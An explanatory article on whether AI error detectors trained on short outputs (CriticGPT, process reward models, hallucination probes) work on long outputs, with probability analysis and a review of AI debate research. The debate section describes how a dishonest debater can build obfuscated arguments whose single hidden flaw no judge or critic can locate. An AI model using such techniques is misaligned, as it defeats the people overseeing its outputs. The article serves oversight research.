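# Do error detectors trained on short responses work on long, multi-part AI outputs?

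## What error detectors are, and what CriticGPT left untested

An error detector is a system that judges whether, or where, an AI model's output is wrong. The output might be a trivia answer, a proof, a page of medical advice or a computer program. Developers use detectors during training to help decide which outputs to reward, and after training to warn users or stop a bad answer partway through. Most detectors are themselves language models, or small attachments to them, because people can't read everything AI models write and increasingly can't judge what they do read. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Critique-RL* (2025) presents training models to criticise other models' outputs as one effective way to address it.

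Most work on error detectors so far has used short text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, say that earlier work on detecting hallucinations (plausible-sounding false statements) mostly dealt with one- or two-sentence answers that make a single claim. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, say that responses in existing tests of reward models are tens to hundreds of tokens long (a token is a chunk of text that a language model processes, usually a bit shorter than an English word). People now want to check long reports, reasoning chains of thousands of tokens, whole codebases and the records of AI agents that took many steps to finish a task.

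Some skill at finding errors in short text plausibly carries over to long outputs, since a wrong date is the same error in a one-line answer as on page forty. But long outputs can also contain errors that a one-line answer can't, such as a contradiction between page three and page forty.

### Critics, reward models and probes

A critic is a language model that reads an output and writes comments naming its errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its summarisation data. The source is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that he is Steve from Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critic's one-sentence comment is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Much of the appeal of critics is that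 a person can check a comment like this against the story in seconds.

A reward model scores or ranks outputs by quality. For example, given two answers to "what is 17 times 6?", it might assign 3.1 to "102" and −0.4 to "112" (invented numbers; only the order matters). A classifier reward model computes its score with an extra output layer added to a language model, while a generative reward model outputs its judgment as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses about the simplest generative version. The input is a problem and a solution followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the output is "Yes" or "No".

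A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the mistake is. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) show a school algebra problem in which a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. The solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and gets 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. If the solution had contained 5x = 6x − 7 instead, a good PRM would give the earlier lines high scores and that line a low one. Identifying which part of an output is wrong, rather than only that it contains an error, is called localisation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists this as an advantage of PRMs over models that score only the outcome, but notes that somebody has to label every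 intermediate step.

Two details of Lightman and colleagues' method matter for length. Their labellers marked steps only up to the first wrong one, so the training data taught the PRM to find a solution's first error and contained nothing about later mistakes. Their 800,000 step labels cover 75,000 solutions, or about eleven labelled steps each. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, so steps scoring 0.98, 0.97 and 0.05 give the solution a score of about 0.05. An aggregation rule combines many scores into one, whether by taking their product, mean or maximum.

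Probes work differently, since a probe doesn't process the words as text at all. While a language model runs, each token produces a long list of internal numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. For token *i* with activations **h**ᵢ, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues computes

pᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b)

where **w** and b come from training and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The output is the estimated chance that the token belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or similar item, which they call an entity. In the phrase "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are false, so they score the phrase by its single most suspicious token. This is cheap. The probe runs alongside the model as it writes, and can flag a fabricated citation while the sentence is still coming out.

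### Recall, precision and the rest

Recall is the share of real errors a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct items it flags by mistake. Obeso and colleagues used both measures to audit the AI system that labelled their training data. They planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed.

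Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, and it depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a detector with roughly those rates checks a report containing 200 names, dates and figures, of which 10 are wrong. It catches 8 of the 10 errors but also flags about 30 of the 190 correct items, so 8 of its 38 flags are real, a precision of 21%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, is 2PR/(P + R), which here is about 0.33. If 100 of the 200 items were wrong, the same detector's precision would be about 84%. So a precision or F1 score from short answers can't be compared with one from long answers unless the two sets contain errors at similar rates, which they often won't.

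Most detectors produce a graded score, and someone has to choose how high a score must be to count as a flag. AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many errors. The strongest probe that Obeso and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B, which also makes small adjustments to the model itself, reached an AUC of 0.90 on long factual answers. With the threshold set to allow a 10% false positive rate, it caught 72% of the fabricated entities.

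The "items" in a false positive rate can be claims or whole documents, and a detector whose rate seems acceptable by one count may be unusable by the other.

### What grows when an output gets longer

"Length" usually means tokens. But at least four quantities tend to rise together, and they put different demands on a detector.

The number of tokens is the amount of text in a response. Padding adds tokens without adding anything to check. Checkable parts are the units that can each be right or wrong, such as the claims in a report, the steps in a derivation, or the functions in a program. A trivia answer has one checkable part, while the long answers that Obeso and colleagues work with have many, with true and false ones mixed in the same sentence.

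Longer outputs usually contain more errors too, if the model that wrote them makes errors at a steady rate per part. Ten errors in a document make it easier to correctly flag the document, because finding any one of them is enough, but harder to produce a complete list. A study that reports only whether the detector found any error could therefore show performance improving with length while the share of errors found falls.

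An output also contains links between its parts, such as a definition and its later uses, or a function and the code that calls it. These links increase fastest as the output gets longer. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950. Most pairs are unrelated, but the detector isn't told which ones matter. If a report puts a budget at $4 million in one section and $6 million in another, each section can look fine by itself. We can call this a dispersed error, meaning one that no single part contains. Obeso and colleagues describe a similar problem on a smaller scale, which they call a relational error, such as linking a real judge to a real case that the judge never sat on. Their method looks for fabricated entities, and this error doesn't contain one.

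Researchers can separate these quantities, with effort. Huang and colleagues built one test that places the same error at different positions in responses of different lengths. The quantities are much harder to separate in data from ordinary use. In their main benchmark, the preferred responses average 995 tokens for questions answered from retrieved documents and 6,182 for mathematical reasoning, so comparing detector accuracy across those two groups would mean comparing subjects as well as lengths.

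### Two claims that are easy to run together

Even if error detectors always do worse on longer outputs, their short training examples may not be the cause.

Obeso and colleagues trained the Llama-3.3-70B probe on a mixture in which roughly seven of every eight examples were long, but it still reached a higher AUC on short trivia answers (0.98) than on long factual ones (0.90). Training on short examples therefore can't be the main reason for the lower score on long answers. Long text may be harder, its labels may be noisier, or trivia may be an unusually clean task, as the two test sets differ in a lot besides length.

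Testing the second claim instead requires training one detector on short examples and another of the same design on long ones, then running both on the same long outputs. If the detector trained on short examples does worse, short-to-long transfer has failed to some degree, and the size of the gap shows by how much. Obeso and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with probes, and Huang and colleagues varied training length for reward models. Even with this design, two training sets with the same number of examples may provide very different amounts of supervision, because a long example can have dozens of labelled parts while a short one has a single label.

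The difference affects what a developer should do next. If detectors fail on long outputs because they were trained on short ones, the remedy is to pay for long labelled examples, though their high cost is a large part of why people train on short ones. If long outputs are hard for every detector however it was trained, the money would be better spent on something like splitting the output into pieces or checking it several times.

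### OpenAI's first critics

The question comes from two OpenAI projects. In the first, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. The dataset held over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages (short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages), and each summary was two to ten sentences long. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. When someone had written the summary to mislead, labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without, each figure give or take 5 points. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) estimates that the task takes a person about ten minutes per summary, and OpenAI listed the ease of the task as an important limitation.

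Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the same model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw. On summaries, the models were better at telling that an answer was flawed, and larger models didn't close the gap. On two of the four synthetic tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions, the models were better at naming the flaw. So even on a paragraph of text, a yes-or-no verdict and a useful comment aren't interchangeable measures of detection.

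The 2022 paper comments on length only once. The team trained the critic on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, ran the experiment with labellers on passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, and "noticed no degradation", but the paper gives no measurement for this. The remark is mildly encouraging, but only the source text got longer. The summary under review was still a paragraph long, with as many claims to check as before.

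### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT in June 2024. CriticGPT was meant to improve on the 2022 critics by using a bigger model from the GPT-4 family, realistic tasks and a different training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT was also trained with RLHF, and CriticGPT's immediate purpose was to help the people who compare the outputs.

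The data were questions and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline. The team selected responses that were at least half Python by line count and kept only the largest block of code from each. CriticGPT therefore reviewed only one block of code per response, however long the response was.

In the next step, which the paper calls "tampering", contractors took a working answer, added a subtle bug, and wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, the correct line makes a list of *n* separate empty lists. The tampered line, `[[]] * n`, looks like a tidier way to write the same thing but makes *n* references to a single list, so changing one changes them all.

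Easy bugs would add little to training, so the contractors were asked to test each new bug against an existing critic. If the critic caught it in all three attempts, they were to try a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues say they did not strictly enforce this rule, but they still found that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for other critics and for the research team.

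ChatGPT makes plenty of mistakes unaided, but the team used tampered code mostly because a known bug gives graders something definite to check critiques against. Contractors who compared critiques of ordinary code often disagreed about which was better, and they agreed a good deal more when there was a specific bug to look for. Critics trained without any tampered code also did much worse on automated tests.

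After planting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, and how good it was overall. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then optimised the critic against that reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

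### More comments, more invented bugs

Critiques with more comments catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and more hallucinated bugs, meaning bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues compare this trade-off to the one between recall and precision. They added a final search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets users choose a point on the trade-off without retraining the critic.

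Each CriticGPT comment begins by quoting a piece of the code. The search forces the critic to start such a quotation, which means it has to pick something to complain about, and samples four possible continuations. The reward model scores them and the best two survive. The search then forces a new quotation onto the end of each survivor, and the cycle runs four times in all, which leaves 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of

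reward model score + (length modifier × number of quoted passages)

Raising the length modifier favours longer critiques that flag more doubtful bugs. Across the four settings the team tried, the average rose from two comments per critique to five. The standard version of CriticGPT makes about four, which seems reasonable for a single block of code. A 2,000-line program with thirty bugs would need many more, and the paper contains no experiment on how the number of invented bugs grows in critiques that long.

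### What CriticGPT could do

The main test used naturally occurring bugs, which were errors ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had spotted. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. A person working with CriticGPT beat a person working alone 60% of the time.

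Two separate CriticGPT comparisons both round to 63%. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives that figure for CriticGPT against critiques from ordinary ChatGPT (62.7%). The comparison with humans gave 62.8%.

On bugs that contractors had inserted, the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over human ones rose above 80%. Some of that will be because CriticGPT trained mainly on inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that the version without the search step did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. By analogy, a detector trained on short examples might learn to leave out errors that occur only in long documents, since its training data would contain few of them.

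The models also reported nonexistent problems and nitpicked far more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working alone.

In another experiment, the team ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to programming. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave ratings that low only 6% of the time.

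The 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged, and the contractors rating them had just read an argument that the answer was bad. The 6% comes from a separate re-rating without critiques, so the figures don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of errors found. The result does establish that a critic trained on Python found real faults in ordinary prose answers that a human had passed, which is a good sign for transfer from one subject to another. The paper doesn't give the lengths of those answers, so the result isn't evidence about transfer from short answers to long ones.

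A less successful experiment used very hard competition programming problems. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the right one. An early critic didn't significantly help them. The team suspected that finding plausible solutions had taken so much sampling that a single critique wasn't enough to offset it. So the critics' help was limited even on this kind of code, and the team's suspected explanation involved the difficulty of the problems but not length.

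### What the paper and the post admit

McAleese and colleagues list the gap among their limitations. The code snippets in their evaluations were "typically quite short". The evaluations had "no multi-file support and no repository navigation", so the setting resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 rather than the agents they expected to come. They add that complex real-world bugs can spread over many lines of a program and may be hard to localise or explain, and that they had not investigated such bugs.

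OpenAI's post makes similar points, but it describes the ChatGPT answers that CriticGPT was trained on as "quite short", whereas the paper's remark about shortness is about the evaluation. The post also says that the work dealt with errors that can be pointed out in one place, and leaves errors spread across an answer for future work.

An appendix to the paper shows how short. All figures are in tokens.

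| Training data | Mean answer | 95th percentile answer | Mean model critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified code | 313 | 547 | 226 |
| Code with inserted bugs | 396 | 660 | 310 |

Only 5% of the tampered answers were longer than 660 tokens, which is very roughly 60 to 70 lines of Python. The average critique was more than three quarters as long as the code it criticised, a ratio that would be unworkable for a whole codebase.

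Neither document contains a measurement of whether CriticGPT did worse on longer code. Neither reports how many bugs the critic or the human reviewers caught at different answer lengths, and the data included so few long answers that a breakdown would not have extended far into longer code. The team also did not train a second critic on longer code for comparison. CriticGPT shows that a leading laboratory had not yet checked this in 2024, and had said so. It is weaker evidence that critics fail on long outputs, though people sometimes cite it for that.

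The training method also favours errors confined to one place. Contractors plant bugs by editing a fragment of code, so each bug is usually within that fragment. CriticGPT then responds with comments that are each attached to one quoted passage. A comment could quote one function and explain that it clashes with another, but little in the process would have taught CriticGPT to look for such clashes. This is a bit awkward because the team writes that it chose tampering to get a method that would apply to "long-form and open-ended tasks" with no answer key.

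Researchers have since applied critics to longer work, and OpenAI has built reviewers for whole codebases. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains a critic based on an 8-billion-parameter model to guide much larger coding agents. In one case, the critic detected that an agent was repeating a step and using the wrong tool, and redirected it to an approach that solved the task. *Opera* (2026) applies a critic to coding agents on long tasks and finds that, with stronger agents, the critic's notes rescue more failing runs but also spoil more runs that would have succeeded. Such tests show whether a critic is useful on long tasks, but not how much performance a critic trained only on short examples would lose there. Some new critics are still tested mainly on shorter material. *CriticGen* (2026) focuses its experiments on text reasoning tasks and lists long-form generation among the areas where its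 method needs further validation.

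## What theory predicts as an output grows

A detector's score on whole outputs can change with length even if its accuracy on each part doesn't. Suppose a detector checks each part of an output separately, and judges a part of a hundred-page report as accurately as a one-line answer. Simple probability then determines how well it does on the whole report. When a detector scores worse on long outputs in an experiment, it has become less accurate on each part only if its score is lower than the score calculated this way.

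### False alarms and missed errors

Let f be the false positive rate on a single part and n the number of parts. If the output contains no errors and false alarms occur independently, the chance that the detector flags at least one part is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At f = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% for an error-free output of 10 parts and 63% for one of 100 parts. At f = 5%, the chances are 40% and 99.4%. A detector with a 5% false positive rate, which might be acceptable on one-claim answers, will flag nearly every 100-part report, even those with no errors.

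A study could accurately report that error detection improves, worsens or stays the same as outputs grow, depending on how it measures recall. If a detector catches each error independently with probability r, it finds at least one of k errors with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ and all of them with probability rᵏ. At r = 0.7 and k = 5, those probabilities are 99.8% and 17%. On average, the detector still finds 70% of the errors, as it would in a short answer.

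For precision, the expected number of real flags is rk and the expected number of false ones is f(n − k), so precision is roughly

rk / (rk + f(n − k))

Suppose an output contains two errors, and a detector catches 70% of errors (r = 0.7) and wrongly flags 5% of correct parts (f = 5%). If the output has 10 parts, the detector raises an average of 1.4 correct flags and 0.4 false ones, so its precision is about 78%. If the output has 100 parts, it still raises 1.4 correct flags but also 4.9 false ones, and precision drops to 22%. Precision drops only because errors make up a smaller share of the parts, and with 20 errors in the 100 parts it would be 78% again. Any benchmark that plants one error in each document regardless of length will therefore show precision falling as documents get longer.

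A critic's recall is also limited by the number of comments it writes. If it writes c comments, each naming at most one error, and the output has k errors, its recall can't exceed c/k. At CriticGPT's average of about four comments, the cap is 80% with five errors and 13% with thirty, even if every comment is right. If only a share p of the comments are right, the cap is pc/k. Short training examples could therefore do harm by themselves if they taught a critic to stop after four comments. It would then miss most of the errors in a long document, even if it could recognise every one.

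### Finding the wrong part

If exactly one of n parts is wrong, a random guess finds it with probability 1/n, which is 10% for 10 parts and 1% for 100. A detector that finds the error 30% of the time does three times as well as chance on a 10-part output and 30 times as well on a 100-part output. This makes raw localisation scores hard to compare across output lengths.

The same thing happens to detectors that rank parts by suspicion. If an output has n parts, one of them wrong, and the detector's AUC on parts is a, then an average of (1 − a)(n − 1) correct parts will rank above the wrong one. With an AUC of 0.9, that is 0.9 parts in a 10-part output and 9.9 in a 100-part output. A person working down the list would read about two parts of the short output to reach the error, and about eleven of the long one.

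The problem is worse for dispersed errors, which a detector can't find by looking at parts one at a time. If it compares them two at a time, an output with n parts requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. With a false positive rate of 1% per comparison, it would raise about 0.45 false alarms on the 45 pairs in a 10-part output and about 50 on the 4,950 pairs in a 100-part one. To raise only 0.45 false alarms on the 100-part output, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Some contradictions are visible only across three parts, as when a report gives an office in London 40 staff, an office in Leeds 30, and the whole company 60. There are 120 sets of three among 10 parts and 161,700 among 100. In practice a detector has to choose which comparisons to make, and it will miss some errors because it skipped the relevant comparison.

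### Turning part scores into one score

A single verdict on an output requires combining the scores of its parts, and the rule for combining them can by itself make the verdict depend on the output's length.

Averaging the scores of an output's parts dilutes a single error. Suppose correct parts get a suspicion score of about 0.1 and wrong parts about 0.9. One wrong part raises the mean from 0.1 to 0.18 in a 10-part output, but only to 0.108 in a 100-part output. With n parts, this gap shrinks as 1/n, while the random noise in the mean shrinks only as 1/√n, so the gap relative to the noise shrinks as 1/√n. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise in the mean is roughly bell-shaped, the AUC for telling outputs with one error from clean ones is about 0.81 at 10 parts and 0.61 at 100. Averaging works well when errors are common throughout. If a tenth of the parts are wrong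 at every length, the gap stays at 0.08 while the noise keeps falling, so the detector improves with length.

Taking the maximum avoids the dilution, because one very suspicious part is enough to flag the output. But a long output has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If a developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of clean 10-part outputs, it will flag 40% of clean 100-part outputs.

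The developer can raise the threshold for longer outputs, but this lowers recall. The table assumes that the scores of correct and wrong parts follow bell curves of equal width, with means three standard deviations apart. This separation gives an AUC of 0.98 on individual parts, which is good. For each output length, the developer sets the threshold so that the detector falsely flags 5% of clean outputs.

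| Parts in the output | False positive rate allowed per part | Recall on one wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 39% |

Recall falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom row, even though the detector is no worse at judging any individual part. Some probe designs use a different aggregation rule, partly to address problems like these.

Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did with their PRM, also penalises length. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 give a product of 0.37. Nine such steps and one dubious step scoring 0.5 give 0.46, so the shorter solution ranks higher despite the dubious step. If the scores are accurate and independent probabilities, the penalty is justified, because the hundred-step solution has only a 37% chance of being entirely correct. But if 0.99 is just the highest score that the PRM tends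 to give, the product mostly measures length.

### When the parts aren't independent

False alarms on different parts of an output are often not independent. A detector that mistakes a particular writing style for an error may flag many parts of one report and none of the next. Suppose the false positive rate averages 1% across 100-part outputs, but all the false alarms fall in one output in ten, where the rate is 10%. The detector then flags about 10% of clean outputs, compared with 63% if false alarms were independent. Both cases average one false flag per output, because correlation affects how false flags are spread across outputs without changing their average number.

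Recall behaves similarly. If a detector finds every error in the 70% of documents on subjects it handles well, and none in the other 30%, its average recall is still 0.7. With five errors per document, it has a 70% chance of finding at least one and the same chance of finding all five. If it missed errors independently, those chances would be 99.8% and 17%. If real detectors tend to miss errors for shared reasons, formulas that assume independence overestimate the chance of catching at least one error and underestimate the chance of catching all of them.

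One error can also cause others. If step 3 of a derivation contains a wrong number and steps 4 to 20 use it, the solution has one error or eighteen, depending on the labelling rule. A detector that flags only the absurd final answer gets credit under only some rules.

The assumption that f and r stay constant can also fail. A detector that reads the whole output at once might judge page forty more accurately because page three defines a term used there, or less accurately because the other thirty-nine pages interfere. We can't calculate which effect is larger, so we need experiments to measure them.

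### Errors that nobody can locate

The cases so far assume that a detector examining a wrong part will notice the error at least some of the time. Research on AI debate has found a harder case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a human judges. Each debater tries to narrow the dispute to one small step that the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to read everything. A debater attacking an answer does much the same job as a critic.

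A longer output adds little to the judge's work if the debaters can always find the mistake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of s steps. One debater writes out the result of every step, the opponent names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the step and three to check it. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not account for the work of finding the error.

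*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps, only a few of them are flawed, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being flawed. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

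RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored, illustrates this. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no prime factors picks a number X and makes two claims: it has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number. The debater can then split each range again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and at most two are false because the number has only two prime factors.

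Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on failing to find factors. They worry more about the physics arguments, where they saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step. Their method for constructing these arguments is to pick a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it's wrong, argue that it supports your answer, and repeat.

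In formal logic, someone defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Replacing each assertion with two in this way gives 128 assertions after seven rounds, still with exactly one false. Someone who knows only that F is false has a 1/128 chance of picking out the false assertion, the same as by guessing at random.

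The judge can't reject arguments just because they are long and delicate, since honest ones look similar. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees that already had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they consider probably unreasonable. Even that might not be enough, because with 30 independent steps at 99% each, the chance that all are right is only 74%.

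They conclude that a large argument is trustworthy only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The search can succeed because the argument is small enough to search, or because overturning the conclusion would take many flaws. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, and they did not measure how often detectors or experts fail. They do say that, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

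The dishonest debaters hid errors on purpose. Most AI outputs aren't produced that way, but their errors can still be hard to locate. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, and its author may not know where they are any better than the reviewer does. If each of 100 lines independently had a 5% chance of containing a bug, a reviewer could be 99.4% sure that the code had at least one bug but have no reason to suspect any line more than the others.

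### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the critic only has to give sensible probabilities, rather than point at the error. The prover answers a question and breaks its answer into q subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

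In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. If the two are inconsistent in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the protocol compares the earlier probability with a human judgement instead. The stakes rise each round so that this final check outweighs earlier losses.

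Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. In the older kind of debate, the critic had to pick the false one, with a 1/10 chance in each round and a 1/1,000 chance of following the error through three rounds. In the new protocol, the estimator gives every subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will almost certainly choose a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, so the reward for exposing the error is small. After a second such round, the estimator is off by one percentage point.

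This depends on several assumptions, the main one being stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug because two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be counted wrongly. Choosing that quarter at random gives each supportive study a 1/4 chance of being counted wrongly and always changes the conclusion, so ρ = 4. In a proof where all q steps must hold, making one random step wrong gives each step a 1/q chance of being wrong and always invalidates the proof, so ρ = q.

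Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates of d rounds each before it gets a useful signal, compared with qᵈ if a critic picks among q subclaims at random. With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, that is 64 debates compared with 970,299. For the proof, ρ equals q, so training needs as many debates as it would with random picks.

If an honest prover knows no stable way to break down a correct answer, the protocol rejects that answer, but the lack of stability doesn't make it accept false ones. The prover also has to know the answers to all the subclaims it raises, and the guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, with a bound that includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good enough estimator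 exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one.

The 2025 version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and a revision dated July 2026 has the corrected definition.

Commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020 and excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was discussing the earlier definition of stability, but her objection still applies to the corrected one, as the proof with ρ = q shows. Irving agreed with her opening comment and said he hoped to see more debate experiments with human participants.

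Later theory suggests that the limit is real. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with an opponent who can either object that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual subclaims or pick a subclaim at random, with suitable weights, and continue from there. Suppose a prover claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some conclusion, when most don't. At least a quarter of the papers counted as supportive must then be misreported, so ten random checks catch a lie at least 94% of the time. If the prover instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single misreported paper could reverse the majority, and the opponent has to check all 50.

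Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. Under that restriction, finding a flawed subclaim takes on the order of ρᵈ queries, whatever the rules of the debate.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar boundary with one AI system and no opponent. Spot checks work if the result would survive a small fraction of wrong answers, but if it depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. A long legal contract, one of the paper's motivating examples, seems fragile by the paper's own definition because every passage has to be correct. The paper suggests adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless judge but doesn't make one bad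 clause among two hundred any easier to find.

Attempts to train such systems are at an early stage. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators from small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about passages several thousand words long. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better, and in a sample debate the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but that is hard to establish with small models and shallow debates, which they list among their limitations. They planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol works against obfuscated arguments.

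## Experiments with probes trained on short text

Probes take little compute to train, so researchers can test short-to-long transfer directly by training the same design on different data and comparing the results. Obeso and colleagues trained probes of one design on either short trivia answers or long factual ones, then tested both kinds of probe on both kinds of text. The probes trained on short answers did clearly worse on long text, but the short and long answers also differed in ways other than length.

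### Labelling the long answers

Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with every false detail marked. They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and added about ten times as many questions on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and US court cases. The prompts asked for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent details. Answers could run to 2,048 tokens.

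Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, identified the entities in each answer and checked them using web search. An entity counted as fabricated if the search contradicted it or was inconclusive. The median entity was five tokens long (examples include "Fama, 1970" and "Samos, Greece"), but Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase when the error was in how two real things were related.

These labels are noisy. The audit described earlier found 80.6% recall and a 15.8% false positive rate, and a person who separately checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels.

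The probe's training objective adds up two kinds of penalty:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The left sum runs over tokens and the right sum over labelled entities. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label y, which is 1 for fabricated and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 for all others. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and, by the end, only from the token with the highest predicted probability in each entity.

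### The two-way test

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on either short answers alone or long answers alone. They varied the number of training examples and repeated each run with three random seeds. The short answers came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers, and only the entity that answered the question had a label.

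On long answers, probes trained on short text scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long text. The short-trained probes improved with more short examples, but the gap stayed about the same at every training size. The loss was smaller in the other direction, with probes trained on long text coming within 0.05 AUC of the short-trained probes on trivia.

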